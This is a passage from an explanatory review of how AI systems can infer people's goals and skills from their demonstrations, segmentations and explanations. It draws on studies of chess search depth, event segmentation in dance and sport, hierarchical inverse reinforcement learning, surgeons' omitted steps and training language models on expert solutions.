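| Keep the bishop | 2 | 73% | 12% |
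| Lose the bishop | 3 | 98% | 98% |
| Lose the bishop | 2 | 73% | 98% |

If the system starts by treating both depths as equally likely, then after the same three captures it assigns a 96% probability that the player wants to keep the bishop and looks two moves ahead, and a 3% probability that the player wants to lose it. If the player then avoids one short trap, the probability that they want to lose the bishop falls below 0.1%.

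Fitting β would not have solved the problem. An ordinary player who falls into either trap loses 2 points, so the choice rule predicts the same rate of capture in both, whatever β is. It also predicts that ordinary players will never choose the worse move more than half the time. Both predictions fail for a player who looks two moves ahead.

### Inferring a goal and a budget together

Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, turn this idea into a general method. An inference budget is the amount of computation a person spends before acting, such as the number of moves they look ahead. Nobody can observe it directly, so the method gives each person a probability for every possible budget *b*. The probability of an action is then

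P(action) = Σ P(*b*) × P(action, given the reward and budget *b*)

where Σ means adding up over all the budgets. The method searches for the reward and the budget probabilities that best explain everyone's recorded actions together. People can share one reward while having different budgets, and the same person can have a different budget from one move to the next, as the chess players seem to.

This could be very slow, since the system has to work out what a person would do under every budget. Jacob and colleagues avoid most of this computation by using procedures that improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. To search five moves ahead, a program first has to search one, two, three and four, so a single search gives the answers for all five budgets.

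Jacob and colleagues first tested the method on simulated agents in a maze with five exits, each worth a different amount. The agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead. The method recovered these depths almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the agents' next actions, compared with 20% for a version of the choice rule with a fitted β. The fitted β values hardly differed between agents that looked different distances ahead. However, the simulated agents planned exactly as the method assumes. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining prediction errors to mistakes in the inferred rewards, so the method was better at recovering the agents' limits than their goals.

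The gains were much smaller with real people. In chess, the method predicted 44.2% of moves when the researchers grouped players by strength. A rival method, which fitted how far players relied on search instead of how long they searched, predicted 43.8%, and imitation without search predicted 42.1%. The inferred search budgets made sense, because they rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time available. But the researchers had already estimated the value of positions from about six million moves, and they assumed that everyone wanted to win. The chess test therefore shows that the method can estimate how much people search when the goal is known, but not that it can discover an unknown goal from human play.

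In a third test, people described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. The budget was the number of rounds of reasoning a player did about what the partner would understand. The method inferred that the least successful players described colours literally, while better players sometimes considered how the partner might misread a description. It predicted the intended colour 84.0% of the time, and a fitted β did about as well, at 83.9%.

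Later work extends the approach to goals that nobody has listed in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) notes that, when the possible goals are known, exact inference takes more computation as the number of goals, the planner's budget and the number of observed steps grow. To avoid checking every goal, its method uses recent observations to propose likely goals, then tests them by simulating a planner with a limited budget. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), a robot infers a person's intention from a few demonstrations. It writes candidate goals as short programs, which can include subgoals and rules about order, and evaluates how well a limited planner pursuing each one would explain what the person did. The planner can be limited both in choosing the steps of a task and in carrying out the movements.

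*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) focuses on the planning limits themselves and looks for environments in which people with different limits would behave differently, like the short trap in the bishop example. Random chess positions would be less useful because in many of them a player who looks two moves ahead and one who looks three would choose the same move.

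### Goals and planning flaws that behaviour cannot separate

The bishop example worked partly because the system had only four explanations to consider. A fifth would have fitted just as well: a player with all the ordinary values reversed, who wants to lose the bishop and dislikes winning pawns, but who looks two moves ahead and prefers the moves that serve those goals worst. In every position, this player would behave exactly like the ordinary player who looks two moves ahead.

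Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. So even a record of what someone would do in every situation cannot show what they want. Whatever a system with no further assumptions does, its regret (the value it gives up by not acting optimally) would be at least half the worst possible under some possible reward function.

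Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. One of the simplest explanations by this measure is that the person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. Another is that they value doing exactly what they do, so even their blunders count as successes. The reversed explanation, in which the person has the opposite goal and a planner that pursues it backwards, is only slightly longer than the sensible one because it adds just two minus signs.

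They also argue that the sensible explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones because it has to specify all of a person's biases. This part is a conjecture, and the whole argument depends on using a reasonable programming language. But the reversed explanation is a serious problem even without the conjecture, because changing the sign of both β and the reward in the choice rule leaves every prediction the same. Designers rule this out by assuming that β is never negative.

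Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning people's goals. People regularly judge each other's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. A system also needs some of these, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. They describe one early attempt as promising. It starts with a flexible model of a planner that is close to noisily rational, then adjusts the model to fit a person's systematic mistakes.

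Another possible answer is to assume that people use their limited computation well, so that many apparent biases are sensible shortcuts. This would make the reversed player very unlikely, since nobody would search carefully in order to choose badly. Armstrong and Mindermann think this assumption would be extremely difficult to apply, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. The second objection is weaker for a board game, where a designer can assume that people use their thinking time to try to win.

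Jacob and colleagues' method for estimating inference budgets relies on a similar assumption, that people prefer the better of the options they can see. Under that assumption, behaviour can reveal a great deal about how far they look ahead. Better-chosen environments can also distinguish one search depth from another, but they cannot rule out the reversed player, who searches just as far and then chooses the worst move. Thinking times and eye movements cannot rule out this player either, because the player could examine the same squares for just as long.

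Even in games, people don't always want to win. A parent playing chess with a small child may give away a bishop on purpose. A system that assumes every player wants to win would attribute the move to the parent not looking far enough ahead, and might warn them that it loses the bishop.

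## Dancers, athletes and chess players dividing the same action into parts

In board games, the rules define a move, so everyone's play divides into the same units. Most activities have no such rule. One person may divide making an omelette into two steps and another into twelve, and a training system that counts steps will then give their recordings different weight. Designers can't correct for this by assuming that experts use larger units than beginners, because experts' units are sometimes larger, sometimes smaller and sometimes about the same size. There is better evidence that experts agree with each other about where the units begin and end.

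### Pressing a key at each boundary

Psychologists use the event segmentation task to study how finely people divide an action. A person watches a video and presses a key whenever one meaningful unit of activity ends and another begins. Researchers may ask for the smallest meaningful units (fine segmentation) or the largest (coarse segmentation), or leave the choice to the viewer. *Segmentation of dance movement* (Bläsing, 2015) reports that for everyday activities such as folding laundry, coarse units typically last 30 to 60 seconds and fine units 10 to 20 seconds.

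The usual explanation is that people constantly predict what will happen next, and perceive a boundary when their predictions start to fail. While someone is scrubbing a plate, the next few seconds are easy to predict. Once the plate is clean, prediction is harder, because the person might pick up another plate or leave the kitchen. Experts predict better in their own field, so they might perceive fewer boundaries. But they also notice details that beginners miss, which could lead them to perceive more.

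Researchers also measure agreement (whether people mark the same moments) and nesting (whether a person's coarse units are made up of whole fine units). A cook's units nest well if "prepare the filling" ends at the same moment as a smaller step, such as "grate the cheese".

### Fewer boundaries in dance

Bläsing showed a 92-second video of contemporary dance to 10 professional dancers and 12 sports students who had taken only a few basic dance courses. Each person watched it 20 times and每 time marked the boundaries between parts, without being told how long a part should be. The dancers marked fewer boundaries than the students on every viewing. When Bläsing added music for the last five viewings, the dancers marked even fewer and the students marked more.

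In a second experiment, eight amateur dancers did the task before and after about six weeks of learning the dance. Afterwards they marked fewer boundaries in the middle viewings, but the difference over all 20 viewings was not significant. They had also seen the video many times by then, and the experiment had no comparison group that skipped the lessons, so it is hard to say whether the lessons caused the change.

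In *Breaking it Down*, Adams and Wiley (2025) found a similar pattern in ballet. Five students with at least ten years of training divided a 50-step sequence into fewer units than 40 students with no formal dance training, and agreed more about where the units began and ended.

These results may be partly specific to dance. Contemporary dancers learn to perform long phrases without visible breaks, and Bläsing suggests that this also affects how they watch. One dancer saw the whole phrase as "in a flow" and said that dividing it did not feel natural.

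### More boundaries in chess and basketball

In *Event Segmentation in Chess*, Pförtner and Hristova (2024) showed regular players on a chess website two games of 80 moves, at three seconds per move. Everyone divided each game once into fine units and once into coarse ones. After exclusions, the main comparison was between nine experts and nine novices. In *How Chess Expertise Reshapes Event Segmentation*, a release of data from the study, Pfoertner (2026) reports that the experts marked about twice as many boundaries as the novices in both the fine and coarse divisions. The games contained well-known openings, which experts could recognise as units and novices might not notice.

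The experts' units also nested better, although one of the two measures is weaker evidence of this. Experts' coarse boundaries coincided with their fine ones more often than novices' did, even after allowing for chance. The average time between each coarse boundary and the nearest fine one was also shorter for experts. But Pförtner and Hristova's figures imply that experts' average was only about 2.8 seconds shorter than chance would predict, compared with 7.4 seconds for novices, so the experts' shorter times may largely reflect how many boundaries they marked.

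In basketball, whether knowledgeable viewers divide the action into more parts than others do depends on the instructions. Newberry, Feller and Bailey (2021), in *Influences of domain knowledge on segmentation and memory*, compared 33 students who scored well on a basketball quiz with 59 who scored badly. When asked for fine units, the knowledgeable students marked about 53 boundaries per clip and the others about 37. When asked for coarse units, the knowledgeable students marked about 20 and the others about 23, which was not a significant difference. The knowledgeable students agreed more about the coarse boundaries, and their fine units fit better within their coarse ones.

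However, they also marked more fine boundaries than the others (42 compared with 32) in clips of Overwatch, a video game that neither group knew well. Part of the difference may therefore come from how carefully they did the task rather than from what they knew about basketball. The quiz measured knowledge of basketball, not skill at playing it.

When people aren't told how finely to divide the action, knowledge seems to make less difference. Feller's *Event segmentation and expertise* (2018) found no apparent effect of knowledge on how people divided basketball clips. *The effects of domain knowledge and event structure on event processing* (2022) again found that people who knew more about basketball were no more or less likely to mark boundaries, but their boundaries depended less on single actions, such as passes and shots. Two people can therefore mark the same number of units while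 using different cues to find them.

### Same grain, more agreement

In the largest of the martial arts and dance studies, skill had no clear effect on how finely people divided the action. Stadler, Kraft and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Representations in Athletes*, showed videos of 12 taekwondo routines to 24 taekwondo experts and 29 people who played other sports. The experts left an average of 6.6 seconds between key presses and the others 5.5 seconds, but individuals varied so much that this difference was not significant. Some people pressed about five times per video and others 36. Individuals kept to a similar level of detail when they repeated the task, so the variation was mostly a stable personal habit. Similarly, the biggest difference in the physics sorting experiments was between people who made a few large groups and people who made many small ones.

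Yet the experts agreed on about six boundaries per video and the novices on about three. The experts agreed just as well on routines from a rival taekwondo federation whose style most of them had not trained in. One reason may be that they rarely separated an attack from the defensive move that has to follow it. In dance, by contrast, *Expert Event Segmentation of Dance Is Genre-Specific and Primes Verbal Memory* reports that experts' segmentation is specific to their own genre.

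*A Goal Bias in Action* (Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2017) compared how experts and novices divided an Olympic figure skating routine. Ten trainers first marked the start and end of each element, such as a jump or spin. Another 25 professional skaters and trainers and 46 novices then divided the routine into the largest natural units. About 69% of these experts' boundaries matched the trainers' starts and ends, compared with 50% to 55% of the novices'. Boundaries placed at random would have matched about 28% of the time. Half the novices had watched the routine once beforehand, but this made no significant difference.

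| Study | Activity | Experts and novices | Boundaries marked by experts | Agreement among experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bläsing | Contemporary dance | 10 and 12 | Fewer | Not measured |
| Adams and Wiley | Ballet | 5 and 40 | Fewer | Higher |
| Stadler and colleagues | Taekwondo | 24 and 29 | No clear difference | Higher |
| Newberry and colleagues | Basketball | 33 and 59 | More fine, similar coarse | Higher for coarse units |
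| Pförtner and Hristova | Chess | 9 and 9 | About twice as many | No significant difference |

"Better organised" describes experts more accurately than "coarser" or "finer", but the evidence is thin. Only the chess and basketball studies measured nesting, and the ballet study had just five experts. There are also null results. Levine and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which saxophone players and novices divided a video of someone assembling a saxophone in much the same way, perhaps because everyone has put objects together. *Knowledge-based intervention improves older adult recognition memory for novel activity* found that teaching older adults about an unfamiliar activity helped them recognise it later but did not change how they divided it.

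The lower agreement among novices fits the noisy-expert assumption fairly well. Taekwondo novices mostly just agreed less with each other, as they would if they made random errors, whereas physics students often agreed on a grouping that physicists rejected. The differences in the number of boundaries are harder to explain as noise. Someone who presses the key slightly too early or too late still presses it just as often, so random timing errors would not make sports students mark more boundaries than dancers on all 20 viewings.

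All these studies measure how people divide an action they are watching, while training systems usually record what people do. How people divide an action may be related to how they perform it. Adams and Wiley describe an interview study in which expert dancers said they practised a routine one chunk at a time, while novices often went back to the beginning. But a person could see making an omelette as two steps and still use 60 separate movements to make it.

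### When a beginner's recording counts three times

Suppose an expert's recording of a task contains 20 steps and a beginner's contains 60. Behavioural cloning usually minimises the average error over all recorded steps:

loss = (total error on all 80 steps) / 80

The beginner supplied 60 of the 80 steps and the expert supplied 20, so the beginner's recording counts three times as much as the expert's, even though the designer may think of this as equal pooling.

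This can change what the policy does. Suppose the chef takes the omelette off the flame as soon as the edges set, which adds one step to the data. The beginner waits for three steps and then takes it off, which adds four. If the pan looks the same to the robot throughout, the data contain five examples of what to do in that situation, three of waiting and two of taking the omelette off. A policy that matches these proportions will wait 60% of the time.

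The designer could instead average the error within each recording and then average across people. Each of the chef's steps would then count three times as much as each of the beginner's. The two examples of taking the pan off would have a total weight of 3 + 1 = 4, and the three examples of waiting would have a total weight of 3. The policy would wait 43% of the time, so its most likely action would change from waiting to taking the pan off. This correction gives people equal weight, and the designer doesn't need to know who is more skilled.

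It has a cost, because it also reduces the weight of any useful extra steps, such as those that rescue a torn omelette.

Extra steps can come from taking longer or from dividing the action more finely. If a robot records a movement ten times a second, a beginner who takes three times as long will produce three times as many steps, however they think about the task. Grain affects the count when people or software divide the recording into units, such as named subtasks, and the weights may then have little to do with skill. If Stadler and colleagues' participants had divided demonstrations as they divided the videos, some would have counted seven times as much as others because of personal habit.

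Some systems record the divisions as well as the actions. *SPLASH!* (2025) collects demonstrations labelled by subtask, partly to help behavioural cloning handle unfamiliar situations. Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, tested whether such labels help an AI agent that edits slides. They gave the agent the same recorded actions either as a flat list or in groups with names such as "Apply bold formatting".

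On 43 tasks with vague instructions, the agent succeeded 76.7% of the time without a demonstration, 86.0% with the flat list and 90.7% with the groups. The difference between the list and the groups was only two tasks. Each group also had a name indicating its purpose, so the benefit may not have come from the grouping itself. On 42 tasks with precise instructions, demonstrations in any format made no significant difference.

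### Adding up the possible divisions

Inverse reinforcement learning can make a related mistake by treating every recorded action as a separate decision. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a taxi driver whose workplace is next to a passenger's destination. The driver takes the familiar route to work first and then goes on to the destination, even though a shorter route exists. A system that models each junction as a new decision may infer that the driver likes the street outside the workplace.

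Hierarchical goal inference allows for the possibility that one decision produced several actions. It assumes that people have skills, such as "drive to work", which they choose as a whole and then carry out. (Researchers call these options.) The recording shows only the actions, so the system adds up every way of dividing them into skills:

P(actions | reward) = Σ P(actions | *d*) × P(*d* | reward)

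Here *d* is one possible division. P(actions | *d*) is the probability that the skills in *d* would produce exactly the recorded actions. P(*d* | reward) is the product of the probabilities of the decisions in *d*. Each decision follows the usual choice rule, applied to skills instead of single actions. A single action, such as turning left, counts as a very short skill.

Suppose the driver takes four moves to make a trip that needs only three, because the third move turns off towards the workplace. The driver might want to arrive quickly, or might enjoy that street. In either case, the driver has a 40% chance of choosing "drive to work" at the start and then an 80% chance of going on to the destination, so the probability of this division is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

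The driver might also have chosen each move separately. Suppose the first move has a 50% chance and each later one an 80% chance, except that a driver in a hurry has only a 5% chance of turning off towards the workplace.

| Driver's goal | Four separate decisions | "Drive to work", then one move | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrive quickly | 0.016 | 0.32 | 0.336 |
| Enjoy the street | 0.256 | 0.32 | 0.576 |

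A system that considers only separate decisions will calculate that the trip is 16 times more likely if the driver enjoys the street than if the driver wants to arrive quickly (0.256 / 0.016), while one that considers both divisions will calculate that it is only 1.7 times more likely. Suppose both systems start with a 99% probability that the driver wants to arrive quickly. After five identical trips, the first will put the probability that the driver enjoys the street at almost 100%, and the second will put it at 13%.

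Cundy and Filan found a similar difference in a simulated taxi world. When they gave their system the driver's skills, it kept assigning a high probability to the true reward as they added more trips, while the standard method assigned it a lower and lower probability. In another test, they gave the system only a list of 16 places the driver might know how to reach, not the driver's actual skills. After five trips, it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for the standard method.

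Cundy and Filan also tested the idea on people's recorded actions. In Wikispeedia, players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. They assumed that players know how to reach certain common articles, such as "United States" or "Europe", and use them as stepping stones. Their model used a player's first few clicks to predict which of two articles was the target. Allowing for stepping stones raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%, and the model fitted players' clicks best when it included about 150 such articles. This is evidence that people organise their actions into larger units, but Cundy and Filan did not compare strong players with weak ones, so it does not show whether those units change with skill.

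### When people divide the task differently

The sum over divisions helps only if it includes the skills that people use. Suppose a designer builds the list of skills from expert drivers, who never go by way of the workplace. The system would then have to explain a beginner's detour as a series of separate decisions, and would again conclude that the beginner likes the street. Lowering the beginner's β would make the detour less surprising, but the system would also learn less from everything else the beginner did.

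A better approach is to assume that each person has their own set of skills and average over the possible sets, weighting each by its plausibility. Jacob and colleagues treat possible search budgets in a similar way. People can then share a goal while dividing the task differently, so a beginner's unusual route need not count as evidence of an unusual goal.

The main difficulty is computation, because Cundy and Filan's procedure lists every division that fits the recorded actions. If a route involves five landmarks and a driver could head for each one from ten different places, there are about 100,000 divisions to check. The number of possible skill sets is far larger. Cundy and Filan consider the method impractical for long recordings of complex behaviour unless good models of people can rule out most of the possibilities.

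*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem more manageable by starting from known ways to break a task down. Each goal is a task that divides into smaller tasks and finally into single actions. The system estimates how likely a person is to choose each breakdown, put its actions in a particular order and produce what the observer has seen so far. It then adds up these probabilities for each goal and compares the goals. If a cook picked up a plate that appeared in no soup recipe, an earlier system would rule out "make soup", but the new one can treat the plate as irrelevant and keep soup as a likely goal. The new system outperformed the earlier one on two planning benchmarks.

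However, Zhang and colleagues assume that people prefer breakdowns with a lower penalty, such as the number of subtasks. With β = 1, this makes a two-part way of doing a task about 55 times as likely as a six-part way. If a beginner divides soup-making into six parts, the system may favour another goal that explains the same actions with a shorter plan. A designer could avoid this by estimating the penalty separately for beginners, if there are enough recordings whose goals are already known.

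Other methods infer the divisions from the recordings. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) divides unlabelled demonstrations into stretches with different intentions and infers a separate reward for each. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes a method that starts a new subtask where the pattern of movement changes. Such methods don't need a list of skills, but a change in movement isn't always a change of purpose. In the taekwondo study, 74% of novices said they used kicks or punches to find boundaries, compared with 39% of experts. A method that relies on movement may therefore divide an expert's performance as a novice would.

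Even with a perfect list of skills, a system may need many recordings to identify a goal. In the taxi example, each identical trip is weak evidence, and it would take nine of them to make enjoying the street a more likely goal than arriving quickly. A trip from the other side of town would be more informative, because a driver who only wanted to arrive quickly would have less reason to pass the workplace.

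The system could also ask the person questions. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) describes a way to plan questions to find out which intermediate states a person expects a machine to pass through on the way to a goal. This is useful when the person and the machine understand the task differently, because the person may not think to mention a step that seems obvious to them. For the taxi, one question about whether the route has to pass the workplace could reveal more than many extra recordings of the same trip.

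## Experts and beginners teaching the same task

A system can learn a goal from what people say about it instead of inferring it from what they do. Training data for language models include worked solutions, instructions and critiques of other people's answers. Skilled people often leave out steps that a learner needs, but their explanations can still prepare a learner better for new tasks than beginners' explanations. The best teacher may therefore depend on what the learner has to do next.

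### Wiring a circuit

Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001), in *Bothered by abstraction*, asked experts and beginners to explain to novices how to wire an electronic circuit. The experts' instructions contained more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners', and fewer concrete ones. For a task like this, an abstract statement might be "the current needs a complete path back to the battery", and a concrete one might be "clip the red wire to the left-hand post".

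Novices taught by beginners did better at wiring the circuit than novices taught by experts, and reported fewer problems with the instructions. On a different task in the same domain, the novices taught by experts did better. Hinds and colleagues suggest that the experts' abstract concepts helped these novices apply what they had learned to the new task.

Erich Keil (2022) adds in a blog post that the experts' pupils also improved more than the beginners' pupils when they repeated the original task. The experts' pupils had started from a lower level, so they may have had more room to improve. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of being taught by a beginner could shrink with practice.

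### Abstract or well connected

Abstraction may not be what helped the experts' pupils. In *Experts' Explanations Engage Novices in Deep-Processing*, Lachner and Nückles (2013) gave each of 68 new medicine and biology students one of four written explanations of bacterial endocarditis, an infection of the heart valves. Cardiologists with at least 15 years of experience wrote two of the explanations, and fifth-year medical students wrote the other two.

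The readers then answered multiple-choice questions about the disease and two questions on applying what they had learned, such as whether endocarditis can cause a stroke. On the application questions, the cardiologists' readers averaged 5.4 points out of 9 and the students' readers 3.6, a difference of about one standard deviation. On the multiple-choice questions, the two groups averaged 4.8 and 4.2 out of 9, not a significant difference.

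This result supports half of the trade-off in the circuit experiment. The experts' readers again did better on new problems, but the less expert writers' readers did no better on anything. One reason may be that recalling facts about a disease differs from carrying out a procedure, where a missing step can stop the learner.

Lachner and Nückles attribute the experts' advantage to coherence. A typical cardiologist's explanation contained 24 concepts, all connected, while a typical student's contained 52 concepts in eight fragments. In an earlier experiment, they found that the number of fragments accounted for how well readers applied their knowledge, but the amount of detail left out had no effect.

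However, the researchers chose the cardiologists' explanations with the fewest fragments and the students' explanations with the most. The comparison is therefore as much between well-connected and disjointed texts as between experts and students, and it rests on only four texts. If coherence is what matters, a designer could choose coherent explanations regardless of who wrote them.

### Advice from the best players

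People who perform best at a task do not always give the most useful advice about it. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) reports a series of experiments on this with 8,693 participants. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* describes the main one, in which 100 people played six rounds of a word game and then wrote advice for future players. Players had 60 seconds to find as many words as possible in a grid of letters.

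Another 2,085 people then played the game. Those who received advice from a randomly chosen adviser after their first round improved. But advice from the best performers helped no more, on average, than advice from the others. A similar experiment with darts gave similar results.

Players nevertheless thought the best performers' advice had helped them more, although they knew nothing about who had written it. Two research assistants coded the advice for seven properties, including how articulate, authoritative and easy to act on it was. The best performers had made more suggestions, and only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice. That number did not predict how much they improved.

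If annotators compare pieces of advice as these players did, a reward model trained on their comparisons will learn to score longer lists of suggestions higher, however many annotators there are. A designer could avoid this by scoring advice on how much people improve after following it, though measuring improvement is much slower than asking for a rating.

The experiments did not test whether the best performers' advice would have helped with a different task, so they do not contradict the results on circuits and heart disease. They also measured improvement over only a few rounds. Young (2022), in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice*, points out that players with more time might have used more of the suggestions. Young also relays a distinction between advice on how to do something and advice on what to do. A billionaire investor may be unable to teach anyone to invest,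 but their views on what to buy could still be valuable.

### Steps that surgeons leave out

Surgeons provide some of the clearest evidence about what experts omit. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) recorded three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens the airway through the front of the neck. The researchers compared what each expert said with a list of 46 steps they had compiled by interviewing three other surgeons.

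| Kind of step | Steps on the list | Average number omitted | Share omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Action | 27 | 14 | 51% |
| Decision | 5 | 3.6 | 73% |

Even when the experts mentioned an action, they often did not explain how to perform it. They explained how for only 13% of the actions on the list.

In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012) studied how trauma surgeons described inserting an emergency shunt, a tube that carries blood past a damaged stretch of artery. Surgeons who described the procedure without help left out nearly 70% of the necessary decisions.

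Automation is the usual explanation for why experts leave out steps when they teach. A beginner carries out a new skill deliberately, checking each condition before acting. With practice, the condition starts to trigger the action without conscious thought. A beginner making an omelette may check whether the butter has stopped foaming before pouring in the eggs. A chef pours them in at the right moment without thinking about the butter, and may not mention it when teaching.

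Automation would explain why experts so easily leave out decisions, since they may no longer experience them as decisions. But neither study of surgeons measured automation. The experts may also have skipped things they expected a trainee to know, and some omissions could reflect differences in how surgeons operate.

### Interviews that recover missing steps

Cognitive task analysis is a way to recover what experts leave out. It usually involves a structured interview about the parts of a task that an observer cannot see. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* describes these as the decisions and analyses behind an expert's actions, and the knowledge they depend on. An interviewer might ask a chef how they know the eggs are ready, or what they would do if the butter browned too soon.

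In the cricothyrotomy study, each expert surgeon first described the operation without prompts, covering an average of 20 of its 46 steps. The interviewer's prompts helped them report more, raising the average to 31. One careful interview therefore still missed an average of 15 steps.

Interviewing several surgeons may not be enough either. If three surgeons each left out a random 26 of the 46 steps when unprompted, all three would miss any given step about 18% of the time (0.565³), so together they would miss about eight steps. But if practice has automated the same steps for every surgeon, they will tend to leave out the same ones, and interviewing a hundred without prompts might reveal little more than interviewing one. This systematic error becomes more common with skill. Prompts help because they change what each person reports, which combining interviews does not do.

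Clark and colleagues found similar results. One surgeon, interviewed using cognitive task analysis, gave a description about 70% more complete and accurate than those of nine surgeons who had no such interview. Because only one surgeon was interviewed this way, it is hard to separate the method's effect from that surgeon's ability. Among the other nine, having instruments and visual aids to hand also made descriptions more complete.

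Better descriptions of a task seem to lead to better learning. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* reports that training based on cognitive task analysis made hip replacements faster and more accurate, with fewer errors.

### Training models on expert solutions

Omitted steps can do more harm to a language model than to a human reader. A model trained to imitate a written solution learns to predict each line from the lines before it. If the expert skipped line 2, the model learns to skip it too, even if it can't work out line 3 without it.

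Suppose nine experts skip line 2 of a solution and one beginner writes it out correctly. A model that matches these proportions will skip the line 90% of the time, or 96% if the designer gives each expert three times the beginner's weight. Now suppose the model gets line 3 right 50% of the time when it skips line 2, and 95% of the time when it writes line 2 out. It will get line 3 right 54.5% of the time if everyone has equal weight, and 51.6% if the experts have triple weight. If someone adds the missing line to the nine expert solutions, the model will get line 3 right 95% of the time.

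Estimating skill from the data may not help. *REALM* (2026), a method for training language models on labels from annotators of unequal skill, treats each label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess, with more weight on the guess when the annotator is less expert. This mixture does not describe an omission that most experts share, because such an omission is not random. On these solutions, such a method would probably treat the beginner as the unreliable one.

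Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, tested what happens when a model fills the gaps before training. They used 417 competition mathematics problems that a small open model had failed to solve in 32 attempts, along with solutions from an online mathematics community. Training the model directly on these solutions made it worse on new problems, even though it did very well on the problems it had trained on.

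Mendes and colleagues then gave a copy of the model the expert's solution and asked it to write out the reasoning in full. In one geometry problem, for example, the expert had not explained why an angle was acute, and the longer version did. However, a model that already knows the next result may force the argument towards it instead of deriving it. To discourage this, the researchers used a second copy that saw only the key results, which made it more likely to jump from one to the next. They trained the model to minimise

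loss = (distance from the copy with the full solution) − γ × (distance from the copy with only the key results)

where distance measures how much two models' predictions for the next word or symbol differ, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The model therefore learns to reason like the first copy and unlike the second.

With this method, the share of problems the model could solve at least once in 128 attempts rose by up to 31%. When the researchers instead gave the model only the final answers and asked it to explain them, training on those explanations made the model worse. The training seems to have required both the expert's ideas and the steps the expert had left out.

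### When writing more is not enough

Asking experts to write in more detail has not worked so well. For *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025), Du, Kisačanin and colleagues asked former competitive problem solvers to write solutions to 50 mathematics problems and document their thinking in great detail. The researchers trained a language model on these solutions and tested it on 256 competition problems. They did the same with solutions of roughly similar length from a reasoning model, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering.

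The model answered 5.5% of the test problems correctly on average after training on the human solutions, and 19.3% after training on the reasoning model's solutions. The researchers revised the human solutions three times. They added false starts and special cases, then put the steps in the order someone might discover them, because people had often stated a conclusion before the reasoning that led to it. None of these versions did better than the first.

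The correctness of the solutions does not explain the difference. When Du and colleagues trained the model on 50 of the reasoning model's solutions that ended in wrong answers, it still got 21.2% of the test problems right. Keeping only correct solutions would have discarded equally useful data.

Du and colleagues suggest that the human solutions worked badly partly because several people had written them in different styles. The reasoning model also came from the same family as the model they were training, so its solutions may have been easier to imitate. Both experiments compared human experts' solutions with text a model had written or expanded. Because they included no solutions by weaker mathematicians, they cannot show whether a beginner's fuller account would be better training data than an expert's.

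Language models can also learn from experts that don't explain their actions. *LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on the actions of programs such as game engines. The model proposes several explanations for each action, and the method keeps those that make the model more likely to choose that action. In a larger test, this brought the model five times closer to the expert program than the strongest similar method did.

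As with the chef's low flame, an explanation can predict an expert's action without being the real reason for it. This matters if a system is meant to learn what the expert wants, though it may not if the system only has to choose the same actions.

### Goals from experts, steps from beginners

Suppose a chef tells a robot to take the omelette off the flame while the middle is still soft. A beginner, who has just succeeded for the first time, tells it to take the omelette off after 90 seconds. The robot can choose 60, 90, 120 or 150 seconds. The right time is 90 seconds on the beginner's stove but 60 on a hotter one.

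A robot that follows the beginner will succeed immediately on the beginner's stove and fail every time on the hotter one. A robot that follows the chef and picks a time at random has a 25% chance of succeeding on its first attempt on either stove. But it can check whether the middle is soft, so if it tries a different time after each failure, it will succeed within four attempts, and in 2.5 on average. It can judge its own results because the chef's instruction describes the goal, while the beginner's describes an action that achieves the goal in one situation.

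This matches the pattern in the circuit experiment but may not explain it. It suggests that a designer could use experts' abstract statements to train a reward model or write a grading guide, and use more concrete accounts for behavioural cloning. Similarly, a reward model can learn what counts as a fault from an expert's comment that an argument is circular, but a chatbot may not learn from that comment what to write instead. A designer cannot make this distinction with a single skill weight for each person.

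Beginners' accounts still need checking, since a beginner may accurately record a step that is wrong or unnecessary. The physics students who sorted problems by whether they involved ramps or springs would probably have written concrete explanations, some of them for the wrong method. A beginner could write down every step and an expert could then correct the result.

Using a language model to write the beginner's account may not work. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud (2026)* notes that models learn largely from explanations written by experts, which may make it hard for them to reproduce a beginner's misconceptions and uncertainty. The paper's subtitle describes their imitations of students as "overly coherent, verbose, and confident".

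### How models differ from human pupils

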